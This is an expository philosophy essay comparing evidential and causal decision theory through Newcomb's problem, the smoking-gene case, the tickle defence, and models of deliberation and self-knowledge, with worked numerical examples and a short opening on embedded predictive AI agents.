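Some researchers want agents to keep the evidence that Ortega and colleagues would discard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions and observations and updates its beliefs on both. When it considers an action, it uses the probability of an observation given the action, not given do(action). The interventional version would update only on observations, as in the rule about learning from effects.

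Self-AIXI, an earlier design, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its actions are evidence only about its own policy. In the newer design, an action can also change what the agent believes about the rest of the universe.

Such an agent can avoid a lasting delusion in the box game if it considers the possibility that it is only guessing. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that its choices always find the prize, as the expert's do, and 0.1 that they are random. It values opening a box at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it turns down the sure payment of 0.7. If it plays repeatedly, with the prize placed at random each time, it keeps opening boxes until it finds a frog. The frog rules out the first possibility, so the agent then values opening a box at 0.5 and takes the payment from then on. On average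 it opens two boxes, including the one with the frog, and earns 0.4 less in total than if it had taken the payment each time.

The model trained only on the expert's records is like an agent that starts by assigning probability 1 to perfect tracking, so a frog can't correct it. It lacks what Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of truth", which requires an agent to give the true universe some probability from the start. If an agent meets this condition, its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth.

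They use ordinary conditional probabilities for two reasons. First, current AI models estimate these probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. Second, an agent's action can be real evidence about other agents that resemble it. If two copies of the same program face the same choice, each copy's action is a good guide to what the other will do, even though neither affects the other. An agent that treated its action purely as an intervention would ignore this evidence.

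## Newcomb's problem

A person's choice in Newcomb's problem, as with the two copies of a program, is evidence about something it can't affect, in this case what someone else did the day before. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right with probability p, whichever option she takes. She knows all of this and cares only about the money.

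| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The expected utilities and the lifts

If the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full whenever the predictor was right. If she takes both, it is full only if he was wrong. So:

V(one box) = 1,000,000p

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher V when 1,000,000(2p − 1) is more than 1,000, or when p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, V is 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

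For U, let r be the agent's present probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice can't affect the contents, so she uses r for both options:

U(one box) = 1,000,000r

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000r + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever r is. Subtracting U from V gives the lifts:

L(one box) = 1,000,000(p − r)

L(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − p − r)

The value of r depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box. These are the figures when p is 0.9:

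| Act credence for one box | r | Lift of one box | Lift of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 720,000 | −80,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 400,000 | −400,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 80,000 | −720,000 |

The lifts differ by 800,000 in every row. In general they differ by 1,000,000(2p − 1), which doesn't depend on r, so no prior belief about the box can make the evidence cancel. It cancels only if p is 0.5, when the prediction is no better than a coin toss.

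The threshold is so low that the problem doesn't require an almost perfect predictor. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor with present-day technology could pass the threshold by using statistical patterns in people's choices, and that the rational choice would then be to take both boxes. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, had described even a version with 90% accuracy as science fiction.

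Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy is a different case, because the predictor could achieve it only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Suppose she considers the two equally likely and wants the original to get the money. Taking one box then has a 0.5 chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, while taking both has a 0.5 chance of gaining an extra $1,000. Under CDT, she should therefore also take one box. In the usual version of the problem, the agent is sure that her choice doesn't affect whether the predictor puts in the money.

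### What the choice is evidence of

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the payoff table, and the agent knows this before she chooses. Her choice is evidence about which column she is in, but on the causal reading it is no evidence about which option is best.

In the driver's case, each road looked better supposing that she took it, so both could have a positive lift. In Newcomb's problem, as with Cheryl and her bananas, the lifts average to zero when weighted by the act credences, so if one-boxing is good news about the agent's situation, two-boxing must be bad news.

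An evidentialist would say the best option is the one with the highest V, which is one-boxing if p is above 0.5005. But the agent can work this out from p alone, so on this reading too, her choice doesn't tell her which option is best. The two sides disagree about whether evidence about her situation should count when she compares her options.

MacDermott and colleagues show where this evidence comes from with a causal graph. It includes the agent's decision rule, which determines how she decides, and the predictor's method, which depends on that rule:

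decision ← decision rule → prediction method → prediction → payoff

Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the payoff, because taking the transparent box adds $1,000. When the agent conditions on her decision, she learns about her decision rule, and through it about the prediction and the payoff. V includes this evidence. An intervention on the decision deletes the arrow from the decision rule to the decision, so only the direct arrow, worth $1,000, still connects the decision to the payoff.

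If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the million is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Under both EDT and CDT, she should then take both boxes.

An agent could estimate V by watching how earlier players fared. She could estimate U from data only if someone assigned choices to players at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. One-boxers and two-boxers in such a trial would find the opaque box full equally often, so the two-boxers would earn $1,000 more on average.

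### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two agents who face the problem once a month, forgetting each round before the next. Eva always takes one box and Casey always takes both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000. Evidentialists ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is the rational choice.

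Wells points out that the argument is circular if it assumes that the rational option is the one with the highest average return among those who choose it, since that is EDT's criterion for rational choice. He restates it as an inference to the best explanation of why Eva is richer than Casey, namely that she chooses more wisely.

Causalists instead attribute the difference in wealth between Eva and Casey to how much money is available to each of them. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, ask us to think of each choice as happening in a room. Eva almost always chooses in a room that contains $1,001,000, and she leaves $1,000 behind. Casey almost always chooses in a room that contains $1,000, and he takes all of it.

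Wells supports this with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but nobody would conclude that they choose wisely, because they would have had the million either way and could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

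The comparison isn't exact, because agents in Bluecomb know their eye color, which screens off the choice from the contents of the box, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes there. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know which room she is in, and her choice is the best evidence she has about it. An evidentialist can therefore agree that Blue was merely lucky and still hold that Eva was wise. The causalist will answer that Eva's choice only reveals which room she is in and doesn't put her in a better one. This is the original disagreement again, so the difference in wealth doesn't settle it.

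Wells tries to break the deadlock with a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill that the agent will have to pay. She can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. A predictor then predicts her choice and sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and he predicts that she will take it for free, the light is on.
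- If it contains the bill and he predicts that she will buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, he tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is always right, V is as follows once she has looked:

| Light | V(buy) | V(take for free) |
|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks buys the box whatever she sees and loses $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

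Here the poorer agent can't blame the contents of the box, because a fair coin decided them for everyone. However, Isaacs and Levinstein, drawing on a reply by Ahmed, object that the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do, so they face different decision problems. Although the agents are equally likely to find the check, they learn different things from the light.

### Dominance

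The case for two-boxing begins with the payoffs. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box is full or empty. A friend who could see inside would therefore tell the agent to take both in either case, so it seems she should take both even without hearing the advice.

Dominance reasoning is safe only if the choice has no effect on the states. In an example from Spencer and Wells, an extortionist threatens to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she is better off not having paid. But she should obviously pay, because paying keeps it intact. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box don't depend on the choice in this way, so the causalist can use dominance there and still pay the extortionist.

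The evidentialist replies that the table presents all the outcomes equally, although the agent should expect some far more than others. According to EDT, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, an agent working out how much she would get by taking both boxes should consider only the possibilities in which she takes both. If the predictor is reliable, the opaque box is empty in most of those. She can realistically expect $1,000,000 if she takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if she takes both.

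Dominance also has a problem that doesn't depend on EDT. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent not to choose. She can press either box's button with either hand, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right. The predictor is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. Whatever the boxes contain, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more. Yet a right-handed press earns $15 on average, and a left-handed one earns $50. Spencer and Wells accept two-boxing but think the agent should use her left hand, so they look for an argument for two-boxing that doesn't rely on dominance.

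### Managing the news

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent who takes one box gives up $1,000 and gets good news about the opaque box, but does nothing to improve its contents. Lewis compared this to the behavior of an ostrich.

EDT seems to favor ignorance most strongly when the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Under EDT, she would then take both boxes whatever she saw. When p is 0.9, looking therefore has a V of 101,000, while not looking and taking only the opaque box has a V of 900,000. Wells calculates that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look. The information is harmless to a causalist, since she takes both boxes either way.

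Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves him right. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer, and other theories recommend taking one box for different reasons. Cohesive decision theory, for example, tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anyone made predictions about her. Isaacs and Levinstein also see some reason to pay not to look, because it stops the agent from later making a choice she now thinks is worse.

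This excuse does not apply to their own case, in which captors holding a prisoner named John have privately flipped a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He first spends two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red or green, and the probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

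John sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in. If he is someone who pays, the light might be red only because he rigged it in the first round. So the red light is weaker evidence of tails if he pays than if he doesn't.

To calculate the probabilities, Isaacs and Levinstein add that one of the two lights is dim and the other bright, in an order that another coin determines. This avoids a dispute about how someone should update if he might have exactly the same experience twice. On one minority view, paying would make no difference to John's probability of torture in the original version. With the addition, the views they consider give the same figures. Suppose the light he sees is dim:

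| | Chance of a dim red light if tails | Chance of a dim red light if heads | Probability of tails given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| John pays | 0.945 | 0.145 | 0.867 |

Paying lowers John's probability of torture from 0.9 to 0.867 and costs him at most $2. Under EDT, he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. But the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on the light, so paying only makes the signal less informative.

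The argument from riches now counts against EDT, because captors torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't, and the payers end up poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare the payers to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a company the day before each attack. If she had paid the company to send false alarms too, each warning would worry her less, but she would have just as many migraines.

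This is stronger evidence for Lewis's charge than Newcomb's problem, because refusing to pay doesn't leave anyone worse off, even on average. The tickle defense, which appeals to what an agent already knows about her own motives, doesn't help either, since the probabilities depend on what John actually chooses. An evidentialist could avoid the mistake by choosing a policy before seeing any light. At that point John's probability of torture is 0.5 whether or not he is going to pay, so he would decide not to pay. But classic EDT evaluates each act using the agent's present evidence, so this would change the theory.

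### Two-boxing and actual value

A driver who takes the longer road has made the worse choice in one sense, even if all her evidence favored it. Her choice had less actual value, which is the value of the outcome an option would bring about given all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, uses actual value to define both kinds of expected utility. U is the agent's present expectation of an option's actual value, and V is her expectation of that value supposing that she takes the option.

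In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know the actual value of either option, but she knows that it is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes. Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, supposes that the boxes contain moral value instead of money, and that the agent cares about exactly what matters morally. According to many moral theories, she ought to do whatever would have the best results given all the facts, and she knows that this means taking both boxes. Yet according to EDT, taking both boxes would be irrational. Schwarz grants that this isn't a contradiction, but finds the combination unattractive.

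Spencer and Wells turn the same thought into an argument for two-boxing. They first explain that a rational agent can't always aim at the highest actual value, because she can't always tell which option has it. Suppose the middle of three boxes contains $9, one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty. The $10 happens to be in the right-hand box, so taking that box has the highest actual value. But the agent doesn't know where the $10 is, so she should take the middle box.

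They say that actual value can guide an agent only if she can know that some option has the highest actual value, and can still know it on the supposition that she takes that option. They call this stable access. The second requirement matters if a predictor put $10 yesterday in a box that he expected her to leave. She could know that the box contains $10 while she expects to leave it, but not on the supposition that she takes it.

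Their argument has two premises:

1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to take it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has stable access to the fact that taking both boxes has the highest actual value.

So the agent is rationally required to take both boxes. Neither kind of expected utility appears in the argument. The argument also doesn't apply to the buttons, because once the agent expects to press a particular button, she thinks the money is probably in the other box.

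Evidentialists can hardly deny the second premise. To reject the first, they need a different account of what makes an option objectively best. Ahmed suggested one to Spencer and Wells, based on what they call e-actual value. An option's e-actual value is what the agent would expect from it if she knew the most detailed description of the facts that her choice is not evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so the description leaves out the box's contents, and one-boxing can then be objectively best.

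The proposal has an odd consequence for the three boxes. Suppose the agent thinks her intuition is slightly better than chance, so that each outer box is 51% likely to contain the $10 if she picks it. Her choice is then evidence about where the $10 is, so the description must also leave out its location. The right-hand box now has an e-actual value of about $5.10, and the middle box has the highest, at $9. So she objectively ought to take the middle box, although the right-hand one contains $10. Similarly, if the driver's choice is even weak evidence about which road is better, the actual facts about the roads no longer settle which turn was objectively best.

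### Does EDT leave room for objective value?

Ahmed and Spencer (2020) argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* that the difficulty extends beyond these two accounts of objective value, and that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values at all. They assume that if options have objective values, an agent who is certain that one option has the highest value should always be rationally permitted to take it.

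The two philosophers reject the seemingly straightforward argument that Newcomb's problem shows EDT breaks this link. An evidentialist can indeed resist that argument by denying that taking both boxes has the higher objective value. The philosophers' successful argument is more general. They argue that, whatever objective value is, some decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem in terms of that value.

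Such a decision would look like this, with objective values in the cells:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the good state is 90% likely if the agent takes A and 10% likely if she takes B. Then V is 9 for A and 2 for B, so EDT forbids B, even though she is certain that B has the higher objective value.

E-actual value would seem to escape this argument if all the facts that the choice is no evidence about could go into a single description. The choice would then be no evidence about which state the agent is in, so an option that is better in every state would also have the higher V. The definition assumes that these facts can always be combined, but sometimes they can't. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the agent chooses between the two boxes. Her choice is no evidence about how the coin landed. It is also no evidence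 about whether the coin matches the opaque box, where heads matches a full box and tails matches an empty one. But together these two facts reveal whether the box is full, and her choice is strong evidence about that. The definition doesn't specify which of the two facts to leave out.

Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to conclude, with one inclined to give up EDT and the other objective values. An evidentialist who gives up objective values can still say that the left road is shorter, but not that turning left was objectively the better option. A choice could then be evidence about the roads, but not about which option is objectively best, because there would be no such fact.

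The link between objective value and rational choice is also open to some doubt. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, treats it as a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, replies that CDT violates this principle too. In his example, a predictor puts $1 in envelope C if he expects Casey to take C, or a larger sum in envelope D if he expects Casey to take D, and leaves the other envelope empty. Suppose the larger sum is $100 and Casey is 99% confident he will take C. If he does take C, he may well know that he will, and so know that C contains more money. But U is 0.99 for C and 1 for D, so according to CDT he should take D.

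Gallow thinks we shouldn't expect a strict connection, because knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error. People can reasonably buy insurance that they know they won't need. This seems right, but it doesn't affect the argument against EDT, which concerns options that an agent is certain are best. If Casey were certain of taking C, U would be 1 for C and 0 for D, and CDT would let him take C. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain that taking both boxes pays more.

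### Making an option rational

In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells also objects to how EDT treats gathering evidence. He starts with a student who has a test tomorrow and doesn't want to study, although she cares about passing and expects to pass only if she studies. He asks whether she could rationally do something that she knows in advance will make slacking off the rational choice.

She could drink a bottle of mouthwash so that she would have to go to the hospital instead of studying, but drinking it would itself be irrational. She could look up how earlier students did and hope to find that studying makes no difference. But she expects to find the opposite, or she wouldn't think she should study. Wells concludes that what she wants is impossible, and that a theory of rationality shouldn't allow it.

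He then describes a problem in which EDT does allow something similar. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $100, and an agent called Sue can take either. Before choosing, she can look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A perfectly reliable predictor used coin tosses to place the money and set the switches, depending on which box he expected her to take. For the red switch, the probabilities are:

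| Prediction | Money in A, red on | Money in A, red off | Money in B, red on | Money in B, red off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue takes A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sue takes B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

If Sue doesn't look, each box has a V of 50, because the money is equally likely to be in either box whatever the prediction was. If she looks, the red switch changes both values:

| Red switch | V(A) | V(B) |
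|---|---|---|
| On | 100 | 66.7 |
| Off | 33.3 | 0 |

Box A has the higher V whichever way the switch is set. The green switch works the same way with the boxes reversed, so B has the higher V on either of its settings. Before she looks, Sue knows that EDT will require her to take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green one. EDT also permits her to look at either. If she looks at the red switch, she will take A, so the switch is on with probability 1/4. Looking at it therefore has a V of 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 33.3 = 50, the same as taking a box immediately.

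Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, and Wells says that it also manages its own requirements. He imagines that Sue has a partner who will share the money but doesn't speak her language. If Sue looks at the red switch and her partner looks at the green one, they will fight over which box to take, and both know this before they look.

CDT does better here if Sue is equally likely to take either box, because U is then 50 for both boxes whatever she sees. If she is already certain that she will take A, then under CDT she should take A when the red switch is on and B when it is off. CDT's recommendation can change in ways she can't predict.

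The example doesn't quite give the student what she wanted, because slacking off was irrational for her from the start, whereas Sue could rationally take either box. Wells can make the cases more alike by adding a one-cent prize for looking at a switch, which makes it irrational to take either box immediately. But the two boxes still start out equally good, and he leaves open whether EDT could ever let someone rationalize an option that starts out worse than the alternative, as slacking off does. Sue also loses nothing by looking, since she wins $50 on average whichever switch she picks. Her case therefore makes EDT's advice look arbitrary, but it doesn't show that following the advice loses money, as John's does.

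## The smoking gene

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor creates the link between the agent's choice and something she can't affect. A gene could create the same kind of link. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a certain gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer:

smoking ← gene → cancer

An agent who enjoys smoking doesn't know whether she has the gene. Smoking would be evidence that she has it, but abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer.

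Suppose 20% of people have the gene. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer is worth −100.

| | Chance of having the gene | Chance of cancer | V | U | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 0.5 | 0.275 | −17.5 | −4 | −13.5 |
| Abstains | 0.059 | 0.076 | −7.6 | −14 | +6.4 |

To calculate U, she uses her present probability of cancer, 0.14, for both options. Under EDT she should abstain, and under CDT she should smoke. The graph has the same shape as the one for Cheryl and her bananas, and the weighted lifts again average to zero.

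The gap between the two options on V depends on how much more likely she is to have the gene if she smokes:

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 45 × [P(gene | smokes) − P(gene | abstains)]

The 45 is the average harm the gene does, since it raises the chance of cancer from 0.05 to 0.5. The difference in brackets, or evidence gap, is 0.44. Smoking has the higher V whenever the evidence gap is below 10/45, or about 0.22, so an evidentialist would smoke if something cut the gap in half. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding gap is 2p − 1, and EDT recommends taking both boxes only if that gap is below 0.001.

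### Whose statistics?

The smoking rates describe people in general, many of whom presumably smoke without calculating anything, so they may not hold for evidentialists. If every evidentialist worked out V from these rates and abstained, those with the gene would abstain just as often as those without it. Abstaining would then be no evidence about the gene among evidentialists, and smoking would have the higher V. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post, calls the standard problem ill-posed because of this inconsistency.

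If every evidentialist smoked, smoking would be no evidence of the gene either, and V would still favor it by 10. So smoking is the only self-consistent choice for agents who all choose in the same way. An evidentialist who abstains because of the general statistics makes the same mistake as the model in the box game, which applied an expert's record to its own random choices.

But evidentialists might not all choose the same way. The gene could give some of them a stronger desire to smoke, and then their choices could still be evidence about whether they have the gene.

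### The tickle defense

In the early 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that EDT gives the right advice here too. A gene can't make someone light a cigarette without affecting how she thinks or feels, and presumably it makes her want to smoke. If she can tell how much she wants to smoke, she already has the evidence about the gene that smoking would have given her. Another forum post, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, explains that cancer correlates with enjoying smoking, and an agent can know without lighting up that she enjoys it.

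Philosophers call this the tickle defense. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a tickle as a reliable signal of some underlying state. If an agent in Newcomb's problem felt a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the opaque box was full, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice.

To see how this works for smoking, suppose the gene acts only through a craving. Of people with the gene, 87.5% have the craving, compared with 12.5% of people without it. People who have the craving smoke 90% of the time and others 10% of the time, whatever their genes. These figures produce the same overall smoking rates as before, 0.8 and 0.2. If smoking is worth 10 to the agent in either case, her options look like this once she has checked whether she has the craving:

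| What she notices | Chance of cancer | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving | 0.336 | −23.6 | −33.6 |
| No craving | 0.066 | 3.4 | −6.6 |

The craving is bad news, but equally bad whether she smokes or abstains. It screens off her choice from the gene, meaning that once she knows she has the craving, her choice is no further evidence about the gene. V therefore equals U in each row, both lifts are zero, and smoking is ahead by 10.

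When the smoker knows about her craving, both lifts are zero, because neither choice is evidence of anything she cares about. This differs from the driver's case, where the two lifts could be equal and positive, and so cancel, because each turn was real evidence for the chosen road.

The defense fails if the gene also influences her choice in another way. Suppose it weakens willpower, so that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the gene smoke, compared with 80% of those without it. If she has the craving, her probability of having the gene is now 0.68 if she smokes and 0.30 if she abstains. The evidence gap is 0.37, well above 0.22, so under EDT she should abstain. Abstaining is strong evidence even though the two smoking rates are fairly close, because among people with the craving, only 5% of those with the gene abstain, compared with 20% of those without it.

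### Beliefs and desires as evidence

Eells gave a more general argument, meant to rule out such extra influences for rational agents. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the rational choice, and that she believes this about herself. If she knows what those beliefs and desires are (a proposition about them is called a metatickle), the gene has no further way to affect her choice, so she is equally likely to smoke whether or not she has it. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

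This deals with willpower by stipulation, since a person who smokes because her resolve fails isn't acting on a rational evaluation of her options. It also covers influences that people don't feel, such as a gene that makes them slightly more optimistic about their health.

Jeffrey's version doesn't mention a common cause. He pointed out that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those she started with. Her choice may be evidence about the gene at the start, but by the end she knows her final beliefs and desires, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

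Huttegger thinks both versions leave a gap, because neither explains how deliberation gets the agent from her initial beliefs to her final ones.

### Getting stuck

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms filled in the missing steps and found that the argument could fail. In his model, the agent starts unsure what she will do and becomes more likely to choose whichever option currently has the higher V. But the change in her act credences also gives her information about herself, which can change V, so she has to evaluate her options again.

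Skyrms accepted that the evidence gap disappears as the agent becomes certain of what she will do, because by then she knows her own mind. But the gap can be large while she is undecided. Huttegger presents the model using Newcomb's problem, and it works the same way for smoking. Let x be her probability of smoking, and suppose, for illustration, that the evidence gap is 0.44 × 4x(1 − x). The gap is then 0.44 when x is 0.5 and falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

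| Probability of smoking (x) | Evidence gap | V(smoke) − V(abstain) | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | +6.2 | Rises |
| 0.148 | 0.22 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −9.9 | Falls |
| 0.852 | 0.22 | 0 | Stays the same unless something disturbs it |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | +6.2 | Rises |

If x starts above 0.852, she becomes certain that she will smoke. If x starts between 0 and 0.852, it settles at 0.148. She then leans towards abstaining, but whenever she gets closer to a firm decision, the evidence gap shrinks and smoking looks better again. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the same formula leaves her with a 0.03% chance of taking both boxes. Skyrms described such an agent as "almost sure that one box is the way to go".

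When she gets stuck, the two options have the same V, so EDT arguably permits either, while CDT permits only smoking. The theories still disagree, even though Skyrms granted Eells and Jeffrey that the evidence disappears once the agent has made up her mind.

Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to reach a decision, which pushes them out of indecision in the later stages. Huttegger objects that this adds a preference about how to deliberate, which isn't part of EDT. It also isn't clear why urgency should push an agent in Newcomb's problem towards two boxes instead of one. At x = 0.148, urgency would seem more likely to push the smoker towards abstaining.

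### Huttegger's repair

Huttegger instead changes how the evidence gap closes. Skyrms tied the gap's size to how certain the agent is about her choice. But the gap should disappear because she knows her own beliefs and desires, and she could know those perfectly well while still undecided. Huttegger therefore lets the gap change separately from her certainty about her choice. As the agent deliberates, P(gene | smokes) and P(gene | abstains) move towards each other, and once they are equal they stay equal. Her act credences still follow V, as in Skyrms's model.

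If the evidence gap keeps halving, the comparison changes as follows:

| Evidence gap | V(smoke) − V(abstain) |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | −9.9 |
| 0.22 | +0.1 |
| 0.11 | +5.0 |
| 0.055 | +7.5 |
| 0 | +10 |

She first leans towards abstaining. Just before the gap reaches 0.22, the two options tie, and in Skyrms's model she would stop there. In Huttegger's model she keeps learning about herself, so the gap continues to shrink, she comes to favor smoking, and she ends up certain that she will smoke. In Newcomb's problem she likewise ends up certain that she will take both boxes. This holds for a large class of models because it doesn't depend on how fast the probabilities change.

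There is a good reason to prefer this to Skyrms's model. An agent who is tied between two options may still have something to learn about herself, as long as her choice is still evidence about the gene. But the model assumes that deliberation closes the evidence gap, which is most of what Eells and Jeffrey needed to show. It proves only that indecision won't get in the way if deliberation closes the gap, not that thinking about whether to smoke will tell an agent what she needs to know about her motives.

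Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. Deliberation might go round in circles, or the agent might believe that a predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out. Huttegger says such an agent doesn't expect to act with "integrity", which means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she accepts, because she thinks some hidden factor also influences her. EDT and CDT can still disagree about what she should do, but only because she expects not to be fully in control of her choice.

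For the smoker, the gap only has to fall below 0.22 before she acts. In Newcomb's problem it has to fall below 0.001, so EDT still recommends one-boxing if the agent even faintly suspects that the predictor knows her better than she knows herself. The tickle defense is therefore much more convincing for the smoking gene than for Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends Huttegger's model to problems in which each option looks worse once the agent expects to take it, and finds that the model may not give a firm answer there.

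Huttegger adds that a causalist without integrity has a similar problem. She will smoke because she uses her unconditional probability of having the gene, but she suspects that something other than her reasons is determining her choice, so she may make the right choice for the wrong reasons.

### Betting on one's own beliefs

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that comparing theories at their best means applying them to an agent who can supply the beliefs and desires they use, much as CDT requires an agent who can weigh causal hypotheses.

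In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein question how realistic that agent is. They point out that a credence, the probability someone gives to a claim, can be any number between 0 and 1, and nobody can feel the difference between 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. People also misjudge larger things, such as whether they want to lose weight more than they want a cookie. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, a person can know that it does. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that our credences, utilities and available acts are not luminous.

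Their main example is about a woman called Jane. Her credence that it will rain is 0.5, but she thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that her credence is 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that costs her $1 if her credence in rain is 0.5 and pays her $2 if it isn't. By her credences, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so standard decision theories recommend taking it. But she is certain to lose, because her credence in rain is 0.5.

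The bet about Jane's credence differs from an ordinary lost bet because nobody with her beliefs could win it. If she bets against rain and it rains, she has been unlucky, since someone with the same beliefs could have won. Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent should never choose an option that must turn out worse, given her actual credences, utilities and available acts.

A bookmaker can exploit Jane even if he doesn't know her credence. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks both are equally likely. He offers her two bets, each of which costs 25 cents and pays $1 if she wins:

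- One pays if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4.
- The other pays if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

If her credence is 0.6, she gives the rain bet a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of paying and buys it. She gives the dry-weather bet a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance and turns it down. But the rain bet can't pay, since her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the dry-weather bet, which can't pay either, so she loses 25 cents in every case.

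Isaacs and Levinstein propose that decision theories should condition on the agent's actual decision situation, meaning her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. They call such theories self-confident, and both EDT and CDT have self-confident versions. If Jane's credence is 0.6, the rain bet has no chance of paying conditional on her having that credence, so she should refuse it.

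Every decision theory already takes an agent's credences and utilities as inputs, whether or not she is certain of them, so it is less odd than it may seem for a theory to use facts that the agent doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine building a robot called Hal who can't be certain of his own credences. His builder can still program how his credences determine his acts, and with a self-confident program Hal would win bets that he would lose with a standard one.

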